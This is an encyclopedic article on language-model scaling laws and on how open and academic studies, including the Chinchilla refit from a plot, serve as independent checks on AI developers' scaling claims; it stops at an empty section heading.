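# Open-weight and academic scaling studies as independent checks on AI developers' scaling claims

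## Scaling laws and the claims developers have made

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to measurements, that relates a neural network's performance to the resources used to train it. For large language models, the AI systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, these resources are the model's size, the amount of training text and the amount of computation. Performance usually means how well the model predicts text it was not trained on. In *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, Weng (2026) calls the regularity of this relation one of the most critical empirical findings in deep learning, and says its core use is deciding how to divide a fixed amount of computation between a bigger model and more text.

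AI developers use scaling laws to plan training runs that are too expensive to repeat, and cite the laws as a reason to expect larger models to be better. Most of the measurements behind these claims are private. Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, acknowledged in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that labs rarely share such data. Outsiders can use experiments with public records as a check, but what they can check depends on the claim.

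### Parameters, tokens, loss and FLOPs

A language model has a large number, N, of adjustable values called parameters. It is trained on D tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually follows. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over text that the developer kept out of training, so a lower loss means better prediction. A loss of 2.58 corresponds to the uncertainty of a choice among about 13 equally likely tokens. This number of tokens, which equals e raised to the power of the loss, is called the perplexity, so the loss is also called "log-perplexity".

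Training compute, C, is a count of single arithmetic operations, or FLOPs. A simple approximation gives it:

C = 6ND

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, estimated that training takes about 6 FLOPs per parameter per token. To process a token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOPs. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much computation, which adds another 4. The approximation ignores the computation needed to relate tokens to one another across a long passage, which is a small share of the total when the model is large and the passage short. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, compared the approximation with exact counts for six models and found that the exact figure was between 0.99 and 1.10 times the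 approximate one. For Llama 3, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens, the approximation gives 3.79 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, and Meta reports 3.8 × 10²⁵. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish put most of the Claude models that the company released in 2026 below 10²⁶ FLOPs each, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

### The two formulas

The simplest scaling law relates loss to compute alone:

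L(C) = E + aC^(−b)

E is the irreducible loss, which remains however much compute a developer uses, because text is partly unpredictable. The constant a sets the height of the curve, and the exponent b sets how fast the rest of the loss shrinks. Subtracting E and plotting the remainder against compute on logarithmic axes gives a straight line. The exponents tend to be small. Kaplan and colleagues, who fitted their laws without E, found that doubling the number of parameters multiplied the loss by only 0.95. The deep-learning theory text *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats such a law as a local empirical model, because different experimental regimes can have different slopes. The mathematics does not guarantee that the line continues past the last measured point.

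The other formula separates the two things that compute pays for:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here the term with A is the loss that comes from a model with too few parameters, and the term with B is the loss that comes from too little text. Hoffmann and colleagues, at Google's laboratory DeepMind, fitted this formula to more than 400 training runs and printed E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Take a budget of 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, enough for a model of 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens. The same budget also covers a model a tenth the size with ten times the text, or the reverse. The printed values give:

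| Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Loss from model size | Loss from limited text | Total with E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 billion | 200 billion | 2,000 | 0.774 | 0.281 | 2.75 |
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 20 | 0.354 | 0.536 | 2.58 |
| 10 billion | 2 billion | 0.2 | 0.162 | 1.021 | 2.87 |

Both extremes waste compute. The lowest loss the formula gives for this budget is 2.57, at about 0.7 billion parameters and 29 billion tokens. The split that gives the lowest loss for a given budget is called compute-optimal. If a developer always uses that split, the formula in N and D reduces to the formula in C, with b = αβ/(α + β). With the values above, b is about 0.15, so using ten times the compute removes about 30 percent of the loss above E.

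### The IsoFLOP experiment

An IsoFLOP experiment locates the compute-optimal split more directly than the calculation above, which assumes a formula for the loss. The experimenter fixes a compute budget and trains models of several sizes, giving each one as many tokens as the budget allows. The final losses form a U-shaped curve when plotted against model size, and a parabola fitted to them estimates the size with the lowest loss. The experimenter then repeats this at other budgets and fits a power law to the best sizes, which predicts the best model size for untested budgets. Hoffmann and colleagues did this at nine budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOPs.

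Developers lower the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) during a run, and Hoffmann and colleagues matched this schedule to the length of each run. The loss measured halfway through a long run is higher than the loss that a run half as long would reach with its own schedule. Repeating an IsoFLOP experiment properly therefore requires a separate run for every point, which takes a lot of compute.

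Meta's Llama Team (2024), in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, used the same method to size its largest model. From experiments at up to 10²² FLOPs, the team estimated that the best size for a budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs was 402 billion parameters, and Meta trained a model with 405 billion. The team also found that the loss curve gets flatter around its minimum as the budget grows, so a moderate error in the split between model size and training data raises the loss only slightly. This matters for outside checks because two studies can disagree about the best model size and still agree closely about the loss it would reach.

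"Compute-optimal" refers only to the compute used in training. Smaller models take less compute to run, so Meta trained its smaller Llama 3 models for much longer than the compute-optimal length.

### Five kinds of claim

Developers' statements about scaling fall into five kinds, and evidence for one often leaves the others open.

The most basic claim is that loss follows a power law. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI made this claim in 2020, based on models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. They published the fitted constants, the architecture and the main training settings. They also described the training text, which came from web pages linked from Reddit, but did not release the text or the losses of individual runs.

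A developer who accepts the power law must still decide how to divide compute between model size and training text. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI put most of any increase in compute into model size, while Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind argued for increasing size and text in equal proportion. Hoffmann and colleagues published their method, fitted values and training settings. DeepMind did not release the weights or its in-house training text, MassiveText, and the paper plots the runs' losses but does not list the values.

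Both of these claims can rest on curves drawn after the fact. Claiming to forecast the loss of a large run is riskier, because the forecast may publicly fail. In the best-known example, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes predicting GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. OpenAI published the form of the scaling law and a plot, but withheld the model's size, the hardware, the training compute and the composition of the data. It measured the loss on its own private code and rescaled the plot's compute axis so that GPT-4 stands at 1. Outsiders can see that GPT-4's point lies on the predicted line, but they cannot convert the compute axis to FLOPs.

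In late 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's internal loss measurements in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026). He explained that OpenAI had hesitated to release them because they give competitors a clearer picture of where it stands. He reported a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham 2026), the data cover 13 models tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, and loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Kaplan responded with Anthropic's curve. Each company measures loss on its own text in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. A larger problem with using the curves as evidence about scaling laws is that they plot loss against time. A fall in loss over time mixes the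 effect of more compute with the effect of better data and methods, and a scaling law concerns the effect of compute.

Loss also does not directly measure what most people want to know, which is whether a model can answer questions or write software. Developers have therefore further claimed that they can forecast benchmark scores. Meta's Llama Team made such a forecast in two steps for ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. It first related training compute to the probability that a model gives to the correct answer, and then related that probability to the share of questions answered correctly. Either step can be wrong even if the other is right. Meta released the weights of the finished models and published the compute budgets, the main training settings and the plots. It described the training data but released neither the data nor the small models used to make the forecast.

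The claims above concern pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The last kind of claim is that reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for good answers, and longer reasoning before each answer also bring steady gains as compute grows. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) supported this claim for its model o1 with two charts of accuracy on a mathematics competition against compute. OpenAI also published many benchmark results, but gave no compute figures, released no weights and hid the model's raw reasoning from users. Evidence about pretraining loss cannot substitute for evidence about these later gains. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, cites two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that have roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning.

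### Grades of openness

What outsiders can test depends on what the developer releases. If the developer publishes only a paper, they have a description and some results. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, but usually without its training data. A fully open release also includes the data, code and training records.

| Claim | Paper only | Open-weight | Fully open |
|---|---|---|---|
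| Loss follows a power law | By repeating the experiment | In part, across the released sizes | Yes |
| Compute has a best split | By repeating the experiment | No | Only if the release includes several splits per budget |
| The loss of a large run can be forecast | No | Only if the developer also publishes the small runs | Yes, by setting the largest model aside |
| Benchmark scores can be forecast | No | In part, across many models | Yes, by setting the largest model aside |
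| Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning scale | No | Yes, by further training and testing of the weights | Yes, from a known starting point |

Repeating a paper's experiment with other data and models tests the general claim, but it does not show whether the developer's own run went as described.

Open weights let outsiders take measurements on the model itself. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) collects parameters, tokens, compute and benchmark scores for many such models. For example, it lists the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 at 8.4 × 10²² FLOPs and 44 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and the 70-billion-parameter version at ten times the compute and 70 percent. Outsiders can also measure loss on text they choose. Ivanov did this for open-weight reasoning models in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*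 and found that capability at a fixed loss still rose about half as fast as the overall open-weight frontier. He was unsure whether this holds for closed models. All such comparisons are weakened by the fact that models from different developers differ in data and method as well as compute.

The fully open suite in *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) removes that difficulty. It contains 16 models of 70 million to 12 billion parameters, in two sets of eight. Within each set, every model saw the same data in the same order, and the release includes 154 saved states of each model and the tools to reconstruct what it had seen at any step. But Pythia cannot settle how best to split compute between model size and training data, because every model trained on about 300 billion tokens, which is over 4,000 tokens per parameter for the smallest and 25 for the largest. The saved states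 cannot substitute for shorter training runs because, as Hoffmann and colleagues explained, they come from the middle of a longer learning-rate schedule.

The grades do not form a strict order, since a developer can release a model's weights and explain very little about it. Meta, for example, published no technical report for its Llama 4 flagship, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also reports that major developers' average transparency score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and that training data and training compute are among the things they disclose least. The index's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), lists OpenAI, Google and xAI among six companies that scored zero for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture.

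Full openness has so far been easiest to find at small scale. The largest Pythia model took about 2 × 10²² FLOPs to train by the 6ND rule, less than a thousandth of the compute used to train the largest Llama 3 model.

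## What makes a check independent

Openness determines which checks outsiders can run, but a check's value also depends on what it shares with the work it tests. Two studies are independent to the extent that an error in one would not also appear in the other. If two teams train models on the same flawed text, or fit their results with the same unsuitable formula, they can reach the same wrong conclusion.

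A check can be more or less independent, and its independence depends on the error in question. If two teams use the same text on different computers, a hardware fault in one team's computers won't affect the other's results, but an oddity in the text can affect both. Having separate authors helps guard against dishonesty and carelessness, but they can still make the same mistake.

Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, calls a result robust if several independent ways of measuring or deriving it agree. If each of m independent methods fails with probability p, they all fail with probability pᵐ, which shrinks quickly as m grows. This reasoning doesn't hold if the methods share faults, and Wimsatt calls the resulting false confidence "illusory robustness".

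Wimsatt's main example is a set of twelve mathematical models of group selection, the idea that evolution can favor some groups over others. Almost all of them predicted that group selection would rarely matter. The biologist Wade then bred flour beetles and found that group selection could overwhelm selection among individuals. Wade went back to the models and found five recurring simplifying assumptions. Every model used at least three of them, and five models used all five. Each assumption was unrealistic and biased the models against group selection. The modelers included sympathizers as well as skeptics, so their opinions do not explain the shared bias.

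### Four kinds of check

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reproducibility of Scientific Results* describes a survey by Gómez, Juristo and Vegas that found more than 79 types of replication. For scaling laws, four kinds of check cover most of the published work.

| Kind of check | What changes | Errors it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Re-analysis of the same data | The calculation | Mistakes in fitting the law |
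| Reproduction with the same method | The people, the computers and chance | Bugs, unreported steps and lucky runs |
| Replication on new data | The training text | Results peculiar to one text |
| Extension to new scales | The model size or compute | Laws that fail outside the measured range |

Re-analysis takes little compute because nobody has to train a model, but any flaws in the original measurements remain. *(Mis)Fitting*, a survey of 51 scaling papers by Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), describes how Besiroglu and colleagues re-analyzed DeepMind's study using 245 data points recovered from one of its figures. Reproduction takes far more compute, and published descriptions often leave out steps that a second team needs.

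Studies tend to mix kinds of independence. In *Cerebras-GPT*, Dey, Gosal and colleagues (2023) followed DeepMind's advice on how to split compute between model size and training text. They used different hardware and code, and trained on the Pile, a public text collection, because DeepMind had released neither its data nor its models. Any of these changes could have explained a disagreement with DeepMind's results. But the two studies agreed on the best ratio of text to model size, and the differences between them make that agreement stronger evidence for the ratio.

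Whether a study that uses different training text still counts as a replication depends on what the original claim was about. Machery (2020), in *What Is a Replication?*, defines a replication as an experiment that takes a new sample of the components the original treated as random factors, meaning components that stand in for a larger population. The random numbers that set a model's starting state are clearly such a component, but it is less clear whether the training text is. A run on the Pile is a replication if DeepMind's law is about language models in general, because DeepMind's text is then one sample among many. If the law is only about models trained on DeepMind's text, the run tests a different claim.

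Fletcher, Jones and Rothman (2021), in *Discussion*, object that this account is too restrictive about what scientists may generalize from a replication and misunderstands how random sampling relates to generalization. Their objection matters here because nobody picks training texts at random, so a researcher who generalizes from two or three texts has to rely on knowing how they differ.

### What shared errors do to the odds

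A small calculation shows how much depends on independence. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false before anyone tests it. Suppose also that a study confirms a true claim with probability 0.8 and a false one with probability 0.2. One confirmation then makes the odds 4 to 1 in favor of the claim. The effect of three confirmations depends on how the studies are related:

| Relation between the three studies | Chance that all confirm a true claim | Chance that all confirm a false claim | Odds after three confirmations |
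|---|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 0.512 | 0.008 | 64 to 1 |
| Every error shared | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 to 1 |
| Even chance of either | 0.656 | 0.104 | about 6.3 to 1 |

If the studies share every error, the second and third add nothing to the first. The last row averages the two rows above it, but its odds are much closer to 4:1 than to 64:1. This is because a false claim would hardly ever pass three independent tests, so if one passes all three, the tests almost certainly shared their errors. Even a 10 percent chance of complete sharing would lower the odds from 64:1 to about 20:1.

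Adding more studies does not fix this. If there is an even chance that the studies share every error, a fourth confirmation lowers the odds that the claim is true from 6.3 to 1 to 6.0 to 1, and further confirmations bring them back toward 4 to 1. Independent studies that are right four times in five should sometimes disagree, so a long run of agreement suggests a common source of error. A single disagreement rules out complete sharing. Two confirmations and one failure leave the odds at 4 to 1, the same as three confirmations from studies that share every error.

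*Derivational Robustness and Independence* applies the same distinction between some support and strong support to agreement among theoretical models. Agreement can raise confidence somewhat without full independence, but high confidence requires showing that every false assumption is independent of the others.

*Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2002) shows that repeating an old test can support a hypothesis more than running a new, separate one. In its model, an instrument is either perfectly reliable or a randomizer, which gives a positive report with probability a regardless of the facts. Suppose a hypothesis has a prior probability of 0.5, and a consequence holds with probability 0.9 if the hypothesis is true and 0.1 if it is false. Suppose also that each instrument has a 0.2 chance of being reliable and that a is 0.2. Two positive reports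 then raise the probability of the hypothesis to 0.80 if they come from a single instrument, but only to 0.77 if they come from separate instruments.

Two positive reports from the same instrument are evidence that it works, because an instrument that reports at random is unlikely to give two positives in a row if a, its chance of giving a positive report, is low. If r is the chance that an instrument is reliable, separate instruments do better in this setup only when (1 − a)(1 − r) is below one half. Here it is 0.64, so separate instruments do not do better.

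This exception probably matters little for scaling laws, because a bad scaling study does not behave like a randomizer. Dey and colleagues put the variation in loss between runs with different random starting states and data order at about 0.35 percent, so chance plays a small part in the results. The more worrying faults, such as a poorly chosen learning rate, push the result in the same direction every time a team repeats the experiment. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, changed the model to give unreliable sources this kind of consistent bias, and found that varied evidence was again better, though exceptions returned once the model allowed for degrees of independence. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) points out that in both models an unreliable instrument gives no relevant information. That assumption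 is too strong for most scaling experiments, since a team with a poor learning rate may get the wrong constants and still see loss fall with compute.

### What the open studies have in common

Two studies can differ in many ways without being independent. In *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, Stegenga and Menon distinguish evidence that relies on different materials, assumptions or theories from evidence that is probabilistically independent, and argue that different materials are not enough. The philosopher Schupbach finds the usual formal definitions of varied evidence unsatisfactory and proposes one based on explanation. That definition suggests asking which other explanation of the earlier results a new study could rule out.

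The open model suites Pythia and Cerebras-GPT were both trained on the Pile, a mostly English text collection that EleutherAI, the research group behind Pythia, assembled from 22 sources. If some feature of the Pile makes loss fall unusually smoothly, it will do so in both suites. Both teams also ran their benchmarks with EleutherAI's testing software, so a bug there would affect both sets of scores. A hardware fault is a much less likely explanation for agreement between their results, because EleutherAI trained on Nvidia chips and Cerebras on its own machines and software.

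The overlap is even greater for the claim that about 20 tokens per parameter is the best ratio. The main Cerebras-GPT models were all trained at roughly that ratio, so to show that higher ratios waste compute, Dey and colleagues compared them with Pythia's models and with values they estimated from DeepMind's plots. Treating Pythia, Cerebras-GPT and DeepMind as three separate confirmations of the ratio therefore means counting some of the same runs twice.

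Both suites also borrowed from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Biderman and colleagues largely followed its architecture and settings, and Cerebras used a similar architecture with learning rates and batch sizes in line with earlier work. This could matter a great deal, because the fitted laws varied dramatically when Li and colleagues tried different rules for choosing the learning rate. Two teams that copy a poor setting from the same predecessor can reach the same wrong law even if they never communicate.

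Commercial interests are another possible source of shared error. Cerebras sells AI computers, and its paper has a section on how easily models scale on them. The company benefits if its models train smoothly and predictably, though it has no obvious reason to prefer 20 tokens per parameter to 10 or 40. It also released the models, so others can measure their loss. Pythia also had commercial support, with computing power provided by the AI company Stability AI.

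Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek published scaling analyses of their own models. Because the two companies used their own data and had no reason to protect a competitor's result, their analyses can serve as checks on the general claims of OpenAI and DeepMind, though not as outside checks on Meta or DeepSeek. But all four companies were spending heavily on larger models and had an interest in scaling looking predictable, which is a reason to give their agreement less weight than agreement among four disinterested groups.

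Scaling studies also depend, less visibly, on a shared formula. Of the 51 papers in the survey by Li and colleagues, 45 fit a power law, and many use the exact form from Kaplan's or Hoffmann's group. Only 13 trained any model with more than 2 billion parameters. If loss departs from a power law in much larger models, more papers of this kind would not reveal it. Most of the surveyed papers do not report any meaningful validation of the law they fit, and only 19 provide their analysis code.

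Li and colleagues also show that a fit can depend on where it starts. Fitting software starts from an initial guess and improves it step by step. When they fit the 245 points recovered from DeepMind's figure starting from DeepMind's published constants, the result was nearly identical to the published law. When they used the full grid of 4,500 starting points instead, they found a law that fit the data better. The first result isn't independent confirmation, because the published constants were among its inputs. The range of the data can also influence the result. Using only the models trained on at most 18 tokens per parameter, they estimated a best ratio for large budgets below 18, and using only those trained on at least 22, they estimated one above 22.

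Even studies that share no data, code or assumptions can mislead readers if only the confirmations are published. In the example above, 15 independent tests of a false claim would produce three confirmations on average. If the other 12 teams publish nothing, readers see only the confirmations and may conclude that the odds are 64 to 1 in favor of the claim.

It is hard to know how often this happens with scaling laws, but other fields have figures. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites a comparison in psychology by Scheel and colleagues, in which 96 percent of results in standard papers were positive, compared with 44 percent where the journal had guaranteed publication whatever the outcome. Closer to scaling laws, *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) examines research that uses machine learning to solve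 equations of fluid flow. Of 232 abstracts that mentioned results, 220 mentioned only positive ones and none mentioned only negative ones. *Position* (2024) argues for publishing negative results in machine learning and attributes their scarcity to gatekeeping against them and incentives to produce positive ones.

Scaling research may do better than this in one respect, because a clear contradiction of a famous result is worth publishing, as Hoffmann's correction of Kaplan's group was. The results most likely to go unpublished are less dramatic. For example, when a small team's scaling law fails to predict the next data point, the team may blame its own inexperience.

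### The unknown-recipe objection

A defender of the closed labs could argue that open work can never refute the labs' claims, however independent it is. A lab's recipe, meaning its architecture, data, optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) and settings, is usually secret, so whenever an open study gets a different result, the lab can say its own recipe is different. Philosophers call this general problem the Duhem-Quine thesis. A test always relies on background assumptions as well as the hypothesis, so a failed prediction does not show which of them is false.

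An outside study can't settle a claim about one private model. OpenAI says that it predicted GPT-4's final loss from much smaller runs. Suppose a university team tries the same method on its own models and misses by a wide margin. That would show that the method can fail, but not that OpenAI's forecast failed, because OpenAI may have had cleaner data or better settings. Someone would have to see OpenAI's records to determine what happened in its runs.

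Some of this uncertainty remains even when a lab has published a paper. Li and colleagues tried to fit the formula from Kaplan's group to several datasets and repeatedly got the absurd result that the best number of data points was one. They could not tell whether the formula or their reconstruction of the procedure was at fault, and they suspect that severe under-reporting in the original paper is part of the reason.

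The objection fails for claims that are supposed to hold generally. If a developer says that language models in general follow a certain rule, any competently trained language model can be a counterexample, even if it was trained with a different recipe from the developer's. For example, papers by OpenAI, DeepMind and others had supported a common view that small models need small batches, a batch being the amount of text that a model processes between adjustments to its parameters. Larger batches were supposed to cause convergence problems in training. Biderman and colleagues trained Pythia models with fewer than 1 billion parameters using batches four to eight times the standard size, and had no such problems. They did not need to know anything about OpenAI's private code to show this. The result leaves open whether large batches use compute efficiently.

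A lab can respond to a counterexample by narrowing its claim, for instance by saying that the law holds only with a certain learning-rate schedule. Outsiders can then test that condition by varying the schedule. Porian and colleagues traced the disagreement between Kaplan's and Hoffmann's groups to a handful of specific choices in this way. If the lab will say only that something in its recipe makes the difference, it has given up the general claim, and outsiders have no reason to expect the same regularity from other companies, or from the lab's own next model if the recipe changes.

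One mismatch is still weak evidence, since the open team may have made a mistake. With the probabilities used above, one failure to confirm a claim divides its odds by 4, and three independent failures divide them by 64. Independence therefore matters as much for refuting a claim as for supporting it. If three teams used the same corpus and borrowed the same settings, one bad setting might explain all three failures. That explanation is much less plausible if the teams used different text, code and learning rates.

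Open studies can also support a closed lab's claim about its own training runs, but only indirectly, by supporting the general claim. If loss follows a power law under every training recipe outsiders try, the lab's report of one is more believable. The strength of that support depends on how well those recipes represent the lab's secret one, and two suites modeled on GPT-3 and trained on the same mostly English text are a small sample.

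## Re-analysis and repetition of the Kaplan and Chinchilla studies

The best-documented case of outsiders checking a developer's scaling law concerns how to divide compute between model size and training text. OpenAI gave one answer in 2020, and DeepMind gave a very different one in 2022. From 2024 on, small teams outside both companies worked out why the answers differed, found a mistake in one of DeepMind's calculations, and confirmed DeepMind's main result.

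### Two answers to one question

Kaplan and colleagues trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, not counting the embeddings, a table that holds a list of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. They recorded the loss throughout each run and looked for the model size with the lowest loss at each level of compute. The best size grew with compute C as C^0.73, which leaves C^0.27 for the training text. By this law, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.4 times as large and use only 1.9 times as much text. Kaplan and colleagues concluded in their discussion that "big models may be more important than big data".

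Kaplan and colleagues also noticed that their laws could not all hold indefinitely. If training text grows as slowly with compute as they recommended, the loss predicted from compute eventually falls below the lowest loss possible with that amount of text. They estimated that this happens at about 9 × 10²³ FLOPs, give or take a factor of ten, and wrote that the laws must break down at or before that point.

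Porian, Wortsman and colleagues write in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) that OpenAI's scaling law influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, or 1.7 tokens per parameter. The ratio was 1.1 for DeepMind's Gopher and 0.5 for Megatron-Turing NLG, which had 530 billion parameters.

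Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and estimated the exponent in three ways. The first method, which takes the lowest loss any run reached at each level of compute, gave 0.50. The second, the IsoFLOP experiment, gave 0.49. The third, which fits the formula for L(N, D) to the final losses of all the runs, gave 0.46. An exponent of 0.5 means that with ten times the compute, the best model has 3.2 times the parameters and trains on 3.2 times the text. The gap between the two laws widens quickly as compute grows. For a thousandfold increase, the best model is 155 times as large under OpenAI's law and 32 times as large under DeepMind's.

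DeepMind then tested its advice on a large run. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and took 5.76 × 10²³ FLOPs to train, but the three methods put the best size for that much compute at between 40 and 70 billion parameters. DeepMind used the same compute to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla answered 67.6 percent of the MMLU questions correctly, against 60.0 percent for Gopher, and did better on 51 of the 57 subjects. The comparison is imperfect because DeepMind also switched to an optimizer it had found to lower the loss. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledged that these were their only two comparable runs at large scale. According to *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024), the result started a trend toward smaller models trained on more text.

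Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind thought the learning-rate schedule partly explained OpenAI's different answer. OpenAI had used the same schedule, about 130 billion tokens long, for every run, which made training on less text look worse than it is. The explanation was plausible, but Porian and colleagues point out that DeepMind had shown only that a mismatched schedule raises the loss, not that it changes the exponent.

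### Rebuilding DeepMind's data from a plot

DeepMind's third method disagreed with the other two by more than the exponents suggest. At Chinchilla's scale, its formula gives about 70 tokens per parameter, while the other methods give about 20, roughly the ratio used to train Chinchilla. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI tried to find out why in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). They did not have DeepMind's results, so they reconstructed them from a scatter plot in DeepMind's paper. They converted the PDF into a vector image, then read each run's model size and compute from its dot's coordinates and its loss, to within about 0.01, from the dot's color. They recovered 245 runs and set aside five whose models were trained on very little text for their size and had unusually high losses.

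Fitting DeepMind's formula to the other 240 runs gave different constants:

| | DeepMind's fit | Refit by Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| Exponent for the best model size | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Best model size for Chinchilla's budget | 40 billion | 72 billion |

The differences matter at small scale too. For a budget of 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, the refit moves the optimum from 0.7 billion parameters and 29 billion tokens to 0.9 billion parameters and 21 billion tokens.

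Besiroglu and colleagues traced the poor fit to two mistakes. One was rounding, which accounts for most of the misfit. The Chinchilla paper gives β as 0.28, but comments left in its source file give 0.2849. The difference of 0.0049 matters because β is the exponent of a very large number, the count of training tokens D. For 10¹¹ tokens, D^0.0049 is about 1.13, so the rounded value makes the loss from limited text 13 percent too large.

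The other mistake was in the fitting procedure. Fitting software stops when further steps seem to bring almost no improvement. DeepMind's code averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up, which made every improvement look hundreds of times smaller, so the software stopped before it reached the best constants. One of the DeepMind paper's lead authors confirmed this after Besiroglu and colleagues published the first version of their paper.

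The early stop also explains why DeepMind's third method seemed so precise. DeepMind reported a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated a standard error of 0.018, which gives an 80 percent confidence interval about 0.05 wide, or 50 times as wide as DeepMind's. Because the width of such an interval shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, matching DeepMind's range would take 2,500 times as many runs as the 240 in the refit, or about 600,000, and DeepMind probably had fewer than 500.

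DeepMind estimated its uncertainty range by refitting the formula to 100 random samples of its data. The software stopped too early each time, so the constants barely moved from their starting values. As a result, the refits nearly all agreed, which made the estimates look more precise than they were.

By then, other researchers had been using the faulty constants for two years. In a summary of their work on Epoch AI's website, Besiroglu and colleagues list studies that relied on the constants, including work on the trade-off between training and running costs, carbon footprints and whether developers would run out of text. Several of the studies were Epoch AI's own. Because these studies relied on constants from DeepMind's formula, they add no evidence for it.

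The corrections strengthen DeepMind's case, because all three methods now point to an exponent near 0.5 and about 20 tokens per parameter. But the refit is less certain than the original fit seemed. For budgets of 10²⁶ FLOPs or more, it is consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

### Disturbing the inputs

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) found another inconsistency in DeepMind's paper, which lists the dimensions and parameter counts of 50 models. For every model, the listed count differs from the count the standard formula gives for those dimensions, by 7.4 percent on average and up to 15.2 percent. A variant of the formula that gives each layer five blocks of attention parameters instead of four matches the listed count for 44 of the 50. When Schaeffer and colleagues fitted the scaling law with each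 of the three sets of counts, the constants did not differ significantly, and the best ratio stayed at about 20 tokens per parameter.

They then distorted the counts on purpose, to see how wrong the counts could be before the result changed:

| Distortion of the parameter counts | Effect on the best number of tokens per parameter |
|---|---|
| Multiply every count by the same number | The ratio shifts, but it stays constant as compute grows |
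| Add the same number to every count, or subtract it | The ratio rises or falls as compute grows |
| Stretch or compress the differences between small and large models | The ratio falls or rises as compute grows |
| Add random noise | The ratio becomes larger and much less certain |

Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that developers can still rely on DeepMind's advice. That seems fair for errors like the ones in the published list, but the fit changed a lot when the team shifted every model's parameter count by the same amount, up to 40 million in either direction. The smallest model has 42 million parameters. The fitted α ranged from 0.20 with the largest subtraction to 0.48 with the largest addition, while β showed no clear trend. If β is about 0.37, the exponent for the best model size is about 0.65 with the largest subtraction and 0.43 with the largest addition. Subtracting 40 million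 parameters from every count is thus enough to move DeepMind's exponent more than halfway to OpenAI's.

The study tests only one input, the parameter counts. It also uses the fitting code that Besiroglu and colleagues wrote, so an error in that code would affect both studies.

The IsoFLOP method also has a weakness. In *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied the method to noise-free artificial losses generated from DeepMind's formula. It recovered the exponent exactly but got the intercept of the fitted line wrong, because it fits a parabola to a curve of loss against model size that is slightly asymmetric. The error was 4.1 percent when model sizes ranged from a sixteenth of the optimum to 16 times the optimum.

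Errors can be much larger in real experiments, where the tested sizes are often not centered on the optimum. Czech and colleagues reconstructed the data from Meta's Llama 3 experiments from a plot and extrapolated the results to the compute budget of the largest Llama 3 model. Fitting parabolas gave an optimal amount of training text about 60 percent larger than fitting the full formula did. Using the parabola estimate would waste only about 6.5 percent of the compute, since loss changes little near its minimum. When Czech and colleagues removed the off-center and nearly flat curves, the two methods gave almost the same answer.

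### Deriving OpenAI's exponent from DeepMind's formula

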